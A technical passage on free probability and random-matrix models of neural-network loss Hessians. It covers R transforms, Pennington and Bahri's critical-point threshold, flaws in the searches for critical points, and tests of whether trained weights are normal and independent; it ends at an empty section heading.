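Ordinary independent random variables commute, so for them tr(ABAB) would equal tr(A²)tr(B²). In the ±1 example, tr(A) and tr(B) are zero and A² = B² = I, so tr(ABAB) is 0 under freeness and 1 under ordinary independence. ABAB and BABA are two of the 16 products in the expansion of (A + B)⁴, which explains the difference between 6 and 8 in the table. The two rules give the same value for every product of up to three factors, so the sum always has the same mean, variance and third moment under both.

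Speicher (2009), in *Free Probability Theory*, stresses that freeness is an analogue of independence, not a generalization of it. Speicher's 2019 lecture notes, also titled *Free Probability Theory*, contain a short proof that two free variables can commute only if at least one of them is a constant. Matrices with independent entries therefore need not be free. Suppose A and B are diagonal matrices, with each diagonal entry set to +1 or −1 by a separate coin flip. All their entries are independent, but the two matrices share their eigenvectors and so commute, which means they are not free. Their sum has eigenvalues −2, 0 and 2.

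Matrices can also be free without any randomness. Chen and colleagues give an example with two 2N × 2N matrices, A and B. A swaps coordinates 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while B swaps 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, ending with the last and the first. Half of each matrix's eigenvalues are +1 and half are −1. The eigenvalues of A + B are 2cos(πk/N) for k from 0 to 2N − 1, and their distribution approaches the arcsine density as N grows. Freeness depends on the relative position of the eigenvectors, and randomness is one way to make that position generic.

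### Why a random rotation makes two matrices free

A Haar orthogonal matrix Q is a uniformly random rotation (possibly with a reflection), so combining it with any fixed rotation leaves its distribution unchanged. The matrix QBQᵀ has the eigenvalues of B, but its eigenvectors point in random directions. Its average over Q has no preferred direction, so it is a multiple of the identity. That multiple is tr(B), because QBQᵀ and B have the same trace. The average of tr(A·QBQᵀ) is therefore exactly tr(A)tr(B) at every size N, as freeness requires.

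Longer products satisfy the freeness condition only in the limit. Suppose that tr(A) = tr(B) = 0, and choose coordinates in which A is diagonal with entries aᵢ. If bᵢⱼ are the entries of QBQᵀ, then

tr(A·QBQᵀ·A·QBQᵀ) = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼbᵢⱼ².

By symmetry, the average of bᵢⱼ² is the same for every off-diagonal entry, about tr(B²)/N. If it were the same on the diagonal too, the sum would be proportional to (Σaᵢ)², which is zero. The diagonal average is about twice as large, but only N of the N² entries are on the diagonal, so ignoring this difference gives an error of order 1/N. For the ±1 matrices, the average of the trace is (N − 2)/((N − 1)(N + 2)), which is zero for N = 2 and about 0.01 for N = 100.

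Voiculescu proved the general result in 1991. In Speicher's version, if A and B are independent, each has a limiting density, and rotation leaves the distribution of B unchanged, then A and B are asymptotically free, meaning that the freeness conditions hold in the limit of large N. The proof first shows this for the average over rotations, then shows that single draws stay close enough to the average for it to hold for almost every draw. Speicher uses complex rotations (unitary matrices). Chen and colleagues state the rule for adding spectra with real rotations as well, the case that applies to a Hessian.

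The GOE meets the rotation condition by definition. Other Wigner matrices do not, but Speicher cites a theorem that a Wigner matrix whose entries have mean zero and finite moments is still asymptotically free from any independent matrix that has a limiting density and whose eigenvalues stay bounded. *Asymptotically liberating sequences of random unitary matrices* (2013) gives many kinds of rotation that are less random than Haar rotation and still produce freeness. Too little rotation, however, does not produce it. In *A continuous semigroup of notions of independence between the classical and the free one* (2008), the rotation moves gradually away from the identity, which gives a continuous family of rules running from ordinary independence to freeness.

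The entries therefore don't have to be normally distributed. The assumption that A and B are independent is much harder to drop, and it is doubtful for H0 and H1 because both depend on the same weights and data.

### The Stieltjes and R transforms

We could now calculate the spectrum of a sum one moment at a time, but it is quicker to put all the moments into a single function. The Stieltjes transform of a density ρ is

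G(z) = ∫ ρ(t)/(z − t) dt,

for complex z with a positive imaginary part. For large z it equals 1/z + m₁/z² + m₂/z³ + …, where mₖ is the k-th moment. For a single matrix A, it is the normalised trace of (zI − A)⁻¹. The sign convention varies: Speicher calls this function the Cauchy transform and keeps the name Stieltjes transform for −G.

The density can be recovered from the values of G just above the real axis:

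ρ(x) = −(1/π) · lim Im G(x + iε), as ε falls to zero.

At height ε, each eigenvalue adds a peak of width about ε and area 1/N to −Im G/π. These peaks sum to a smoothed version of the spectrum, and the smoothing disappears as ε shrinks.

The R transform is defined by the equation

G(R(s) + 1/s) = s.

To find R(s), we solve s = G(z) for z, taking the solution that is large when s is small, and subtract 1/s. The result is a power series, R(s) = κ₁ + κ₂s + κ₃s² + …, whose coefficients are called free cumulants, with κ₁ the mean and κ₂ the variance. For a density with mean zero, κ₄ = m₄ − 2m₂², whereas the ordinary fourth cumulant is m₄ − 3m₂².

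Cumulants can also be defined for mixed products of A and B, and Speicher proved that A and B are free exactly when all the mixed cumulants vanish. Each cumulant of A + B is then the sum of the corresponding cumulants of A and B, so the R transforms add too. Chen and colleagues compare the R transform to the logarithm of the Fourier transform, which adds in the same way for sums of ordinary independent variables.

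### The recipe for free addition

To find the spectrum of A + B when A and B are free:

1. Calculate the Stieltjes transforms G_A and G_B from the two densities.
2. Invert each of them and subtract 1/s, which gives R_A and R_B.
3. Add the R transforms and solve R_A(G) + R_B(G) + 1/G = z for G, the Stieltjes transform of the sum.
4. Take −Im G/π just above the real axis, which gives the density.

In the ±1 example, both matrices have

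G(z) = ½ · 1/(z − 1) + ½ · 1/(z + 1) = z/(z² − 1).

Setting this equal to s gives the quadratic equation sz² − z − s = 0. The solution that grows as s shrinks is z = (1 + √(1 + 4s²))/(2s), so

R(s) = (√(1 + 4s²) − 1)/(2s).

Doubling R and adding 1/s gives √(1 + 4s²)/s. The equation in step 3 is therefore √(1 + 4G²)/G = z, so G(z) = 1/√(z² − 4). Between −2 and 2 the square root is imaginary, and step 4 gives the arcsine density, 1/(π√(4 − x²)). The free sum of these two-point spectra is thus continuous, which cannot happen when we add ordinary independent variables with finitely many values.

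The R transforms of the two classical laws are simpler than their densities:

| Law | R transform |
|---|---|
| semicircle with variance σ² | σ²s |
| Marchenko–Pastur with ratio c = N/n | 1/(1 − cs) |

The semicircle has no free cumulants beyond the variance, so it plays the role in free probability that the normal distribution plays in ordinary probability. The free sum of two semicircles is another semicircle, with the variances added, and a suitably scaled sum of many free variables tends to a semicircle whatever their individual distributions. As a check, substituting R(s) = σ²s into step 3 gives σ²G² − zG + 1 = 0, and the square root in its solution, √(z² − 4σ²), produces the semicircle.

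The Marchenko–Pastur formula follows from free addition. A Wishart matrix XXᵀ/n is the sum of n matrices xxᵀ/n, one for each column x of X. Each has a single nonzero eigenvalue, close to N/n = c, with an eigenvector in a random direction. The R transform of each matrix is approximately (1/N)·c/(1 − cs), and the n transforms add up to 1/(1 − cs). Speicher presents this as the free version of the limit theorem that leads to the Poisson distribution. If the entries of X have variance σ² instead of 1, the R transform is σ²/(1 − σ²cs).

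For a Wigner matrix plus an independent Wishart matrix, as in Pennington and Bahri's model, step 3 is a cubic equation in G, which has an explicit solution. Adams and colleagues tested their method for estimating the spectra of very large matrices on sums of this kind, whose spectra are known.

### Where free addition fails

Freeness is generally exact only in the limit of large matrices. For finite matrices, Chen and colleagues define partial freeness. Two matrices are partially free to order p if all their mixed traces with fewer than p factors obey the freeness rule but at least one with p factors does not. For the swap matrices of size 2N, the first discrepancy comes at order 2N. At size 6 × 6, the sum has eigenvalues ±2 once each and ±1 twice each. Its second and fourth moments are 2 and 6, as for the arcsine density, but its sixth moment is 22 instead of 20.

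Some pairs of matrices are only partially free, however large they are. Chen and colleagues take a diagonal matrix of independent standard normal entries and add a fixed matrix with ones just above and below the diagonal. Physicists use sums like this to describe electrons in disordered materials. The first seven moments of the sum agree with free addition, but the eighth is 1,099 where free addition gives 1,095, and making the matrices larger does not close the gap. This close agreement helps explain why free addition had worked unexpectedly well for such materials. It also means that a histogram that fits the free prediction is weak evidence that the two matrices are free.

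Free addition also predicts only the density of eigenvalues, not individual ones. Suppose the eigenvalues of A lie between −2 and 2, and B has one eigenvalue of 10 and the rest zero. The largest eigenvalue of A + B is then at least 8. But it has a weight of only 1/N in the spectral density, and the R transform of B tends to zero as N grows, so the recipe returns the density of A unchanged. The recipe will miss any outliers of a Hessian for the same reason. For Haar matrices, *The strong asymptotic freeness of Haar and deterministic matrices* (2011) proves a stronger kind of convergence that also covers the largest eigenvalues, but only when the matrices being added have no outliers of their own.

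The most serious problem for applications is that independent entries may not make two matrices free. Let D be diagonal, with +1 in the first half of its positions and −1 in the second half. Let X be symmetric, with independent normal entries in its top-left quarter and zeros elsewhere. Half the eigenvalues of D + X are exactly −1, and the rest form a semicircle around +1. If we reverse the signs in D, half the eigenvalues are exactly +1, and the rest form a semicircle around −1. The spectra of D and X are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those spectra can give both answers.

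The variance of X's entries depends on their position, so X is not a Wigner matrix. Speicher describes an extension of the theory to such matrices, which replaces the single function G(z) with a separate function for each diagonal position. A Hessian whose entries are much larger in some layers than in others would probably need this extension, because the spectra of H0 and H1 do not show which layers the large entries belong to.

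Freeness is easy to assume where it does not hold. *Spectral Estimation with Deformed Decompression* (Ameli, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) corrects such an error in earlier work by Ameli and others. The earlier method predicts the spectrum of a matrix too large to store from the spectrum of a submatrix, and it relied on the claim that choosing rows and columns at random ensures freeness. That choice may not ensure freeness, although projecting onto uniformly random directions does, and the method's requirements fail for all but the simplest covariance matrices. Ameli and colleagues add that no numerical tools currently exist for checking freeness.

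## What does the Wishart-plus-Wigner model predict about critical points?

Pennington and Bahri combine the spectra of H0 and H1 by free addition. They predict that critical points below a threshold energy are minima, and that above it the fraction of downward directions grows as the 3/2 power of the distance from the threshold. Their experiments on small networks support the 3/2 exponent, but the minima lie at energies far above the predicted threshold.

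### The network and the assumptions

The network has n inputs, one hidden layer of n rectified units, n outputs and no bias terms, so it has 2n² weights. With m training examples there are mn example–output pairs, and the ratio of weights to pairs is φ = 2n²/(mn) = 2n/m. In the calculation, n and m grow together with φ fixed. The loss is squared error, scaled so that a loss of nε corresponds to an average squared error of 2ε over the pairs.

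The four primary assumptions are that H0 and H1 are freely independent and that the errors, inputs and weights are all independent normal variables. The errors have mean zero and variance 2ε. A secondary assumption is that the entries of J and H1 are also independent normal variables, which makes H0 = JJᵀ/m a Wishart matrix and H1 a Wigner matrix. These assumptions may not hold for a trained network.

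Critical points also enter the derivation only through the assumption about the errors. Each component of the gradient is an average, over the examples, of errors multiplied by derivatives. If the errors are independent of the derivatives, this average tends to zero as m grows, but the number of components grows too. At an exact critical point, the vector of mn errors is orthogonal to all 2n² rows of J. A random error vector has a fraction φ of its squared length in the directions those rows span (for φ below 1). At φ = ½, then, a change in the weights could still remove half of the squared error in the linear approximation. The model therefore describes points where each component of the gradient is small, which is a weaker condition than being a critical point.

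### From two R transforms to one cubic

The rest is the recipe for free addition. With ratio φ and unit variance for the Wishart matrix, and variance 2ε for the Wigner matrix, the two R transforms add up to

R(s) = 1/(1 − φs) + 2εs.

The Stieltjes transform G(z) of the Hessian's limiting density solves R(G) + 1/G = z. Multiplying out the fractions gives a cubic equation:

2εφG³ − (2ε + φz)G² + (z + φ − 1)G − 1 = 0.

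There are no eigenvalues in the limit where all three solutions are real. Where two of them form a complex pair, the density is the absolute value of their imaginary part divided by π. Ge and colleagues plot this density, which is close to the Marchenko–Pastur law at low energies and approaches a semicircle at high energies.

Integrating the density from minus infinity to zero gives the index. The cubic implies these values:

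| Energy ε | Index at φ = 0 | Index at φ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.064 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | 0.196 | 0.249 |

If the targets have unit variance, ε = 0.5 is the energy of a network that outputs zero for every example. The index rises with φ because H0 has more eigenvalues close to zero, and even a small H1 can make some of them negative. At very high energies, H1 is much larger than H0, and the index approaches ½ for any φ.

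### The energy below which critical points are minima

Let ε_c be the energy at which the lower edge of the spectrum reaches zero. At φ = 0 we can find it without solving the cubic. In this limit example–output pairs far outnumber weights, so the Marchenko–Pastur law shrinks to a single point at 1 and H0 acts as the identity matrix. The Hessian's spectrum is then a semicircle centred at 1 that extends 2√(2ε) to each side. Its lower edge reaches zero when 2√(2ε) = 1, so ε_c = 1/8.

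For other values of φ we need the position of the edge. To the left of the spectrum G is real and negative, so write G = −g with g positive. The equation for G becomes

z = 1/(1 + φg) − 2εg − 1/g.

As g increases from zero, z climbs from minus infinity to a maximum, and this maximum is the lower edge of the spectrum. At ε_c the maximum is exactly zero, so both z and its derivative with respect to g vanish there. Eliminating ε from the two conditions leaves a quadratic equation,

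2φ(1 − φ)g² + (1 − 4φ)g − 2 = 0,

and putting its positive solution back gives the threshold that Pennington and Bahri report:

ε_c = (1/16) · [1 − 20φ − 8φ² + (1 + 8φ)^(3/2)].

The threshold is 0.125 at φ = 0, about 0.0435 at φ = ¼, 0.0113 at φ = ½, 0.0013 at φ = ¾, and zero at φ = 1. With s = √(1 + 8φ), the formula factors into (3 − s)³(1 + s)/128, which is approximately (2/27)(1 − φ)³ near φ = 1. In a larger network trained on the same data, critical points therefore become minima only at a much lower loss, which helps training.

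When φ exceeds 1, the network has more weights than example–output pairs and the formula gives a negative threshold, so every critical point with a positive loss is a saddle. A fraction 1 − 1/φ of the eigenvalues of H0 are zero, and H1 pushes about half of them below zero however small the errors are. At φ = 2, the index is still close to ¼ as the loss approaches zero.

Frye (2020), in *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions*, credits the model with matching the many zero eigenvalues of measured Hessians. The match is only approximate, because adding a Wigner matrix spreads the zeros out. At φ = 2 and ε = 0.001, they range from roughly −0.06 to 0.06.

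The prediction for large networks is also too strong if we apply it to every critical point. Frye cites proofs that poor local minima exist for a wide variety of activation functions at any width. They are easy to construct in a rectified network. If one layer has large negative biases, all its units are off, and the loss is locally constant at a value that can be high. This construction needs biases, which the model's network lacks, but the broader proofs do not depend on it. These proofs can be consistent with the random-matrix prediction because the calculation describes typical matrices, and the poor minima may be rare. A few negative eigenvalues among many also do not change the limiting density, so even below ε_c the density cannot guarantee that a network's critical points are minima.

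### Why the index grows as a 3/2 power

Just above ε_c, a thin sliver of the spectrum lies below zero. Its width is proportional to ε − ε_c, since the edge moves smoothly as the energy changes. (The formula for z gives the speed: the edge falls by 2g for each unit of energy, which is 4 at φ = 0 and about 6.5 at φ = ½.) The density rises from the edge as a square root, because z has a maximum there and is locally a parabola in g. The area of a sliver of width w under a square-root curve is proportional to w^(3/2), so

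α ≈ α₀(φ) · |(ε − ε_c)/ε_c|^(3/2) for ε slightly above ε_c.

The factor α₀ is 2/(3π) (about 0.21) at φ = 0 and about 0.034 at φ = ½. The law holds only near the threshold. At φ = ½, it gives an index of 0.0020 for ε = 0.013 and 0.023 for ε = 0.02, while the cubic gives 0.0018 and 0.015.

This derivation uses little that is specific to Wishart and Wigner matrices. It requires an eigenvalue density that rises as a square root from its lower edge, and an edge that crosses zero at a non-zero speed as the energy changes. Many random matrices satisfy both conditions. Bray and Dean found the same exponent, 3/2, for Gaussian random functions, where the semicircle shifts with the energy instead of widening. An experiment that finds this exponent therefore supports the whole class of models. Measuring ε_c would test the Wishart-plus-Wigner model more specifically, because its value depends on exactly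 where the lower edge lies.

### A version closer to a rectified network

The Wigner matrix is a crude substitute for H1, which we can derive for this network. As in a linear network, the blocks that pair a layer with itself are zero, except where a rectified unit switches on or off. The other entries are mixed derivatives with respect to one weight from each layer, and each is non-zero only if both weights belong to the same hidden unit and that unit is on.

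H1 therefore splits into n blocks, one per hidden unit, each of size 2n × 2n. In each block, the two diagonal quarters are zero, and the off-diagonal quarters are an n × n matrix B and its transpose. B is the error matrix times the transposed input matrix, using only the examples for which the unit is on, divided by m. With n = 20, only one entry of H1 in 40 can be non-zero, whereas a Wigner matrix has random values everywhere.

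Under the primary assumptions, B is a product of two independent matrices with normal entries, and each unit is on for about half the examples. The eigenvalues of the block are the singular values of B, each taken with both signs. Random-matrix theory gives the spectrum of such products, and the R transform of H1 is

R₁(s) = εφs/(2 − εφ²s²).

To lowest order in s, this is (εφ/2)s, the R transform of a semicircle with variance εφ/2. The variance depends on φ, unlike the 2ε of the simple model, because B averages over the examples and independent errors cancel when there are many of them. The average fourth power of H1's eigenvalues is (2 + φ) times the square of their average second power, compared with 2 times for a semicircle, so H1 has somewhat heavier tails.

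H0 is harder to treat, so Pennington and Bahri approximate its spectrum by a Marchenko–Pastur law with an adjustable scale σ, the mean eigenvalue of H0. Its R transform is then σ/(1 − σφs). They therefore keep the secondary assumption's Marchenko–Pastur law for H0 as a fit, but drop its semicircle law for H1. Ge and colleagues compared both laws with the spectra of a random rectified network with n = 20 and m = 160, which makes φ equal to ¼, and found that H0 and H1 each deviate a little from them. For H1, the formula puts the ratio of moments at 2.25 instead of 2, so we should expect a small deviation at that φ. It would be larger for a network with more weights per example.

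The steps that gave the simple threshold also work here. The result is

ε_c = σ² · [27 − 18χ − χ² + 8χ^(3/2)] / [32φ(1 − φ)³], where χ = 1 + 16φ − 8φ².

Because the spectral density still rises as a square root at its lower edge, the index still grows as the 3/2 power of the energy above this threshold, with a different prefactor. The threshold changes a great deal. With σ = 1, it is about 0.63 at φ = ¼, 0.081 at φ = ½ and 0.0063 at φ = ¾. As φ approaches zero, the threshold diverges as 1/(2φ), because H1 averages to zero and nothing is left to produce downward directions. Near φ = 1, it still vanishes as (1 − φ)³, now with a prefactor of 8/27 when σ = 1.

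### The search for critical points

To test the 3/2 law, Pennington and Bahri needed critical points of many indices, but ordinary gradient descent mainly finds minima. They therefore ran gradient descent on the squared length of the gradient, which is zero at every critical point. They took the starting points from ordinary training runs and spread them evenly over the range of losses. They ran about 50,000 searches on networks with n = 16 and tanh units, trained to memorize random data.

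These networks have 512 weights, so a single negative eigenvalue corresponds to an index of about 0.002. The parameter ratio φ is easy to vary by changing the number of examples; 64 examples give φ = ½ and 128 give φ = ¼.

At small index, the energies and indices followed the 3/2 law. The fit treats the threshold as an unknown, and the fitted values turned out to follow a simple rule across different values of φ:

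ε_c ≈ ½(1 − φ)².

Neither version of the theory gives this rule.

| φ | Simple model | Refined model, σ = 1 | Measured rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.0435 | 0.63 | 0.281 |
| ½ | 0.0113 | 0.081 | 0.125 |
| ¾ | 0.0013 | 0.0063 | 0.031 |

### Why the thresholds disagree

Part of the disagreement could come from a difference in scale. The simple model fixes the mean eigenvalue of H0 at 1 and the variance of H1 at 2ε, while in a real network both depend on the size of the weights and inputs. Changing either by a constant factor multiplies every threshold in the column by the same number, so the ratios between thresholds stay the same. Between φ = ¼ and φ = ¾, the measured threshold falls by a factor of 9, while the simple model predicts a factor of 34 and the refined model a factor of about 100. The refined model therefore predicts the dependence on φ less accurately, although it describes H1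 more faithfully.

The refined model could match the measured threshold if the scale σ rose with φ, from about 0.67 at φ = ¼ to 2.2 at φ = ¾. This is conceivable, since a network that fits more of its targets may have larger weights, and the mean eigenvalue of H0 grows with the weights. But if we choose σ at each φ to match the measured threshold, the model no longer predicts the threshold.

The experiment also used a different activation function from the derivation. A hyperbolic-tangent unit is curved, so differentiating twice with respect to first-layer weights does not give zero, and H1 has additional non-zero entries that the refined model leaves out. The network also had only 16 units per layer, which is far from the infinite-width limit.

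The assumption of independent errors may also contribute to the discrepancy between the simple model's threshold and the measured one. A random error vector has a component that rules out a true critical point. This component accounts for a fraction φ of the vector's squared length, so it is small when examples are plentiful and grows with φ. The discrepancy grows with φ too. The measured threshold is about 6 times the simple model's at φ = ¼, 11 times at φ = ½ and 25 times at φ = ¾. This pattern suggests that the independence assumption is partly responsible, though other errors in the model could also grow with φ.

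Pennington and Bahri left explaining the measured rule as an open problem, and no explanation seems to have been published since. The rule makes sense at both extremes. When φ is near zero, the examples vastly outnumber the weights and random targets have no pattern to learn, so a network can do little better than output zero, which gives an energy of ½ for targets of unit variance. At φ = 1, there are as many weights as values to fit, so an exact fit becomes plausible. The square is harder to explain. A linear regression with the same number of free coefficients would leave an energy of ½(1 − φ), because least squares removes the errors in a fraction φ of the directions. At φ = ½ this is 0.25, twice the energy of the networks' minima.

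*Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, by Pennington and Worah, develops random-matrix methods that give the training loss of networks whose first layer stays random while only the second is trained. Without a penalty on the weights, this loss can be found by counting directions. Each output has n adjustable weights for m examples, so the remaining energy is ½(1 − n/m) = ½(1 − φ/2), or 0.375 at φ = ½. Training the first layer as well lowers this to 0.125, so an explanation of the rule has to account for how the hidden units adapt to the random targets. This adaptation makes the weights depend on the data, which violates the model's independence assumption.

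### Did the searches find critical points?

Searching for critical points by minimizing ½|∇L|² has a flaw that chemists had pointed out decades earlier. The gradient of ½|∇L|² is H∇L, where H is the Hessian, so the search stops wherever H∇L is zero. This can happen where ∇L is not zero, if ∇L is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue zero. The loss then has a slope, but to first order the slope does not change along its own direction.

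Searching for critical points by minimizing the squared slope can fail even in one variable. The function x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x has slope x³ − 6x + 9 and only one critical point, at x = −3. The slope has a local minimum of about 3.3 at x = √2, so a search that starts at x = 2 and moves downhill in the squared slope will stop at √2.

How often this happens in a network is hard to judge unless we know where the critical points are. *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (Frye, Wadia and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested several methods on a linear network whose critical points are known from theory. The network is trained to compress 16 inputs into 4 hidden units and reproduce them. If we count critical points that differ only by a change of coordinates in the hidden layer as one, it has a single minimum and 2,516 saddles. Of 150 searches that minimized the squared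 gradient norm, 62.7% got stuck before reaching a critical point. Two variants of Newton's method did better and needed about a hundredth as many steps.

Stuck searches are harmless if the experimenter can recognize and discard them. Pennington and Bahri accepted a point if its squared gradient norm was below 10⁻⁶. In the linear network, Frye and colleagues found this too loose to recover the true losses and indices, and had to tighten it to 10⁻¹⁰. The errors were largest at low losses, where the 3/2 law applies and the fit determines ε_c. Frye and colleagues also computed the index at points along ordinary training runs, without any search, and saw the same upward-curving relation between index and loss. So a curve of that general shape is not evidence that its points are critical points.

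The 2017 experiment spread its starting points evenly over the losses, whereas Dauphin and colleagues spread theirs evenly over training steps. In the linear test, the 2017 method gave a more varied sample of critical points, though both samples were still biased toward those with low losses.

Critical points were harder to find in networks with nonlinear units. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) applied the best method from the linear test to a small nonlinear autoencoder, trained on 10,000 MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Of 100 searches, 14 ended with a squared gradient norm below 10⁻¹⁰, 28 ended where the gradient lay almost entirely in directions of zero curvature, and 58 ended at neither kind of point. Plotting index against loss at the flattest point of each search gave the familiar curve, but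 the 14 probable critical points did not lie along it. They all had the same loss as a network with every weight set to zero, and their index was low but above zero.

A separate network, large enough to memorize 50 images with random labels, also had a local minimum at a high loss. The Wishart-plus-Wigner model predicts only saddles at such a loss, but it was not built to describe classifiers like this network.

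Frye concludes that the earlier results on critical points "need an asterisk". The 2020 paper suggests that flat points could explain some of the gap between the predicted and measured indices. This is plausible but remains a conjecture, because the later experiments used other networks, other data and a different search method, and nobody has shown how many of the 50,000 searches failed. Many may have, since the 10⁻⁶ cutoff falls in the middle of the values at which the nonlinear searches typically stalled. The rule ½(1 − φ)² is easier to check than the 3/2 law, because ordinary gradient descent leads to minima and one can measure their energies without searching for saddles.

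## Are normality, independence and freeness true of trained networks?

Pennington and Bahri's simple model puts the threshold ε_c too low, by a factor that grows with φ, and one or more of its assumptions may be responsible. Normality makes the formulas convenient and is the only one of the three assumptions that is easy to drop. Independence gives H0 and H1 their classical densities, and freeness lets us combine those densities.

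### Normal entries

The semicircle and Marchenko–Pastur laws require only independent entries with mean zero and finite variance, so a model built on them does not need normal entries.

Many entries of a rectified network's Jacobian J are far from normal. The derivative of an output with respect to a second-layer weight is the activation of a hidden unit, which is zero when the unit is off and positive otherwise. Its mean is therefore positive, about 0.40 if the unit's weighted input is standard normal. Universality does not cover entries with a non-zero mean, but in a network with n units per layer, the means add a matrix of rank at most n to J. Since the network has 2n² weights, this rank is too low to change the limiting density, although the added matrix can produce outliers.

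Normality is easier to justify for the entries of H1. Each non-zero entry is a sum, over many examples, of an error times an input, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal if the examples are not too strongly dependent.

Pastur and Slavin (2020), in *On Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a universality theorem for the matrix of derivatives of a whole network's outputs with respect to its inputs, not its weights. If the weights are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and a finite fourth moment, the matrix's singular values have the same limiting density as with normal weights when the widths grow without bound and the depth stays fixed. The single-layer version requires a bounded activation function with a bounded, continuous derivative, so it covers tanh units but not rectified ones. Pastur and Slavin wanted a result that went beyond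 normal weights partly because common ways of initialising networks do not use them.

The spin-glass argument depends much more on normality. In a GOE matrix with P rows, the probability that one of the lowest few eigenvalues lies well inside the semicircle is at most exp(−CP²) for some constant C. The claim that almost all high-loss critical points are high-index saddles relies on this bound. Granziol notes that for other Wigner matrices the known convergence rate is only of order P^(−1/4), about 0.02 for a network with ten million weights, and concludes that the claim no longer holds with overwhelming probability. The original proof does fail without normal entries, but Granziol's conclusion is a little too strong, because convergence may be faster than the guaranteed rate.

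### How normal are trained weights?

In *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025) trained the same small network 1,000 times on MNIST and studied how its weights varied between runs. The network had three hidden layers of 10 units, and they analysed its three 10 × 10 weight matrices. For each matrix, they calculated sums that stay the same if we reorder the rows and columns in the same way, such as the sum of the squared weights. Thirteen of these sums are linear or quadratic in the weights.

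With normally distributed starting weights, the averages of these sums were initially about one standard error from the values for independent weights, as expected. After 50 passes through the data, they were 64 standard errors away on average. The mean squared weight had risen from 0.10 to 0.14, 0.19 and 0.27 in the three matrices, and the mean weight was no longer zero.

The weights had also become correlated. In the last matrix, the squares of the ten row sums add up to 20 on average. Independent weights with the same mean and mean square would give about 31, so the weights in a row partly cancel each other.

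Hirst and Ramgoolam then fitted a normal distribution with 13 parameters, which allows correlations that treat all units alike. They used it to predict 39 cubic and quartic sums, and nearly all the predictions fell well within one standard deviation of the measured averages. This test is more lenient than the first, because with 1,000 runs a standard deviation is about 32 standard errors. Even the independent model's average miss of 64 standard errors is only about two standard deviations.

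The fit also got worse as a layer's width increased from 10 to 640 units. The largest discrepancies were in the sums of the third and fourth powers of the weights, which are sensitive to departures from normality. The widest networks had not settled by the end of training, so these discrepancies might change with longer training. Still, random-matrix theory takes the width to infinity, so the fit would have to improve with width to support it.

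In the narrow networks, training left the weights roughly normal but correlated. Universality would extend the random-matrix results to non-normal weights, but not to correlated ones.

### Independent entries

For a network with one hidden layer and squared loss, the entries of H0 are not those of a Wishart matrix. The derivative of an output with respect to a second-layer weight is a hidden activation if the weight leads to that output, and zero otherwise. Every output receives the same hidden activations. So when the second-layer weights are grouped by output, the block of H0 that pairs them with each other has identical copies of one matrix along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That matrix is the average of hhᵀ over the examples, where h is the vector of hidden activations.

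In the network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs, this block has 10,000 rows and contains 100 copies of a 100 × 100 matrix. It has at most 5,050 different non-zero entries, and each of its eigenvalues occurs at least 100 times. A Wishart matrix of the same size would have about 50 million different entries.

The repetition also changes the spread of the eigenvalues. With 400 examples, φ is ½. The repeated matrix has 100 rows and averages over those examples, so the ratio in its Marchenko–Pastur law would be ¼ even if the activations were independent.

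Independence also fails in deeper networks, even before training. *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (Fan and Wang, 2020) studies JᵀJ, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as JJᵀ and therefore, up to the factor m, as H0. The networks have one output, independent normal weights, and layers whose widths grow in proportion to the number of examples. The entries of the inputs need not be independent, as long as the inputs have nearly equal lengths, each pair is nearly orthogonal, and their spectrum has a limit.

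In these networks the number of weights grows as the square of the number of examples. If the entries of J were independent, JᵀJ would approach a multiple of the identity, with nearly equal eigenvalues. Fan and Wang proved that the eigenvalues instead stay spread out, so the entries are not independent. The limiting density generally depends on the spectrum of the inputs. It can still be calculated by applying an extended Marchenko–Pastur rule layer by layer, and the result agreed with the spectra they measured on CIFAR-10 images.

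H0 and H1 also depend on each other at any setting of the weights, since they share inputs, weights and active units. At a critical point, they also satisfy an exact relation.

### The errors at a critical point

At a critical point, Je = 0, where e is the vector of all mn errors. This gives one linear equation in the errors for each weight. If these equations are independent, they fix a fraction φ of the errors' degrees of freedom and leave (1 − φ)mn free. The count below is for the 100-unit network, which has 20,000 weights.

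| φ | Examples | Errors | Errors left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 800 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| ½ | 400 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 200 | 20,000 | 0 |

In a rectified network, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged, so at least one equation per hidden unit is redundant. This adds only 100 to the last column. The rank formula of Singh and colleagues implies that half the equations are redundant in a linear network, so J determines only a quarter of the errors at φ = ½.

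These constraints would be hard to notice by comparing errors in pairs. If we draw 40,000 independent normal errors and remove the part that violates Je = 0, the typical correlation between two of the resulting errors is only about 0.005 at φ = ½. But for each error, the squared correlations with all the others add up to about φ/(1 − φ). This sum is ⅓ at φ = ¼, 1 at φ = ½ and 4 at φ = 0.8, and it grows without bound as φ approaches 1.

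H1 is a sum of second derivatives weighted by the errors, so the constraints on the errors also affect H1. When φ is small, treating the errors as independent of J may be a tolerable approximation. Near φ = 1, the errors have almost no freedom once J is fixed, and the approximation fails.

The model is inconsistent above φ = 1. It predicts that every critical point with a positive loss is a saddle, but its assumption that J has independent normal entries rules out such points. J would have full rank, so Je = 0 would hold only if every error were zero. Real networks do have critical points with a positive loss, but only where J lacks full rank. For example, the two-weight network with one training example has φ = 2 and a saddle at the origin, where both entries of J are zero and the loss is 0.5.

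The same count explains more simply why the model's threshold falls to zero at φ = 1. If there are at least as many weights as errors and J has full rank, linear algebra alone shows that the only critical points are exact fits. Theorists have constructed poor minima in large networks, but J loses rank at those minima, for example because a whole layer of units is switched off.

### The rotation test

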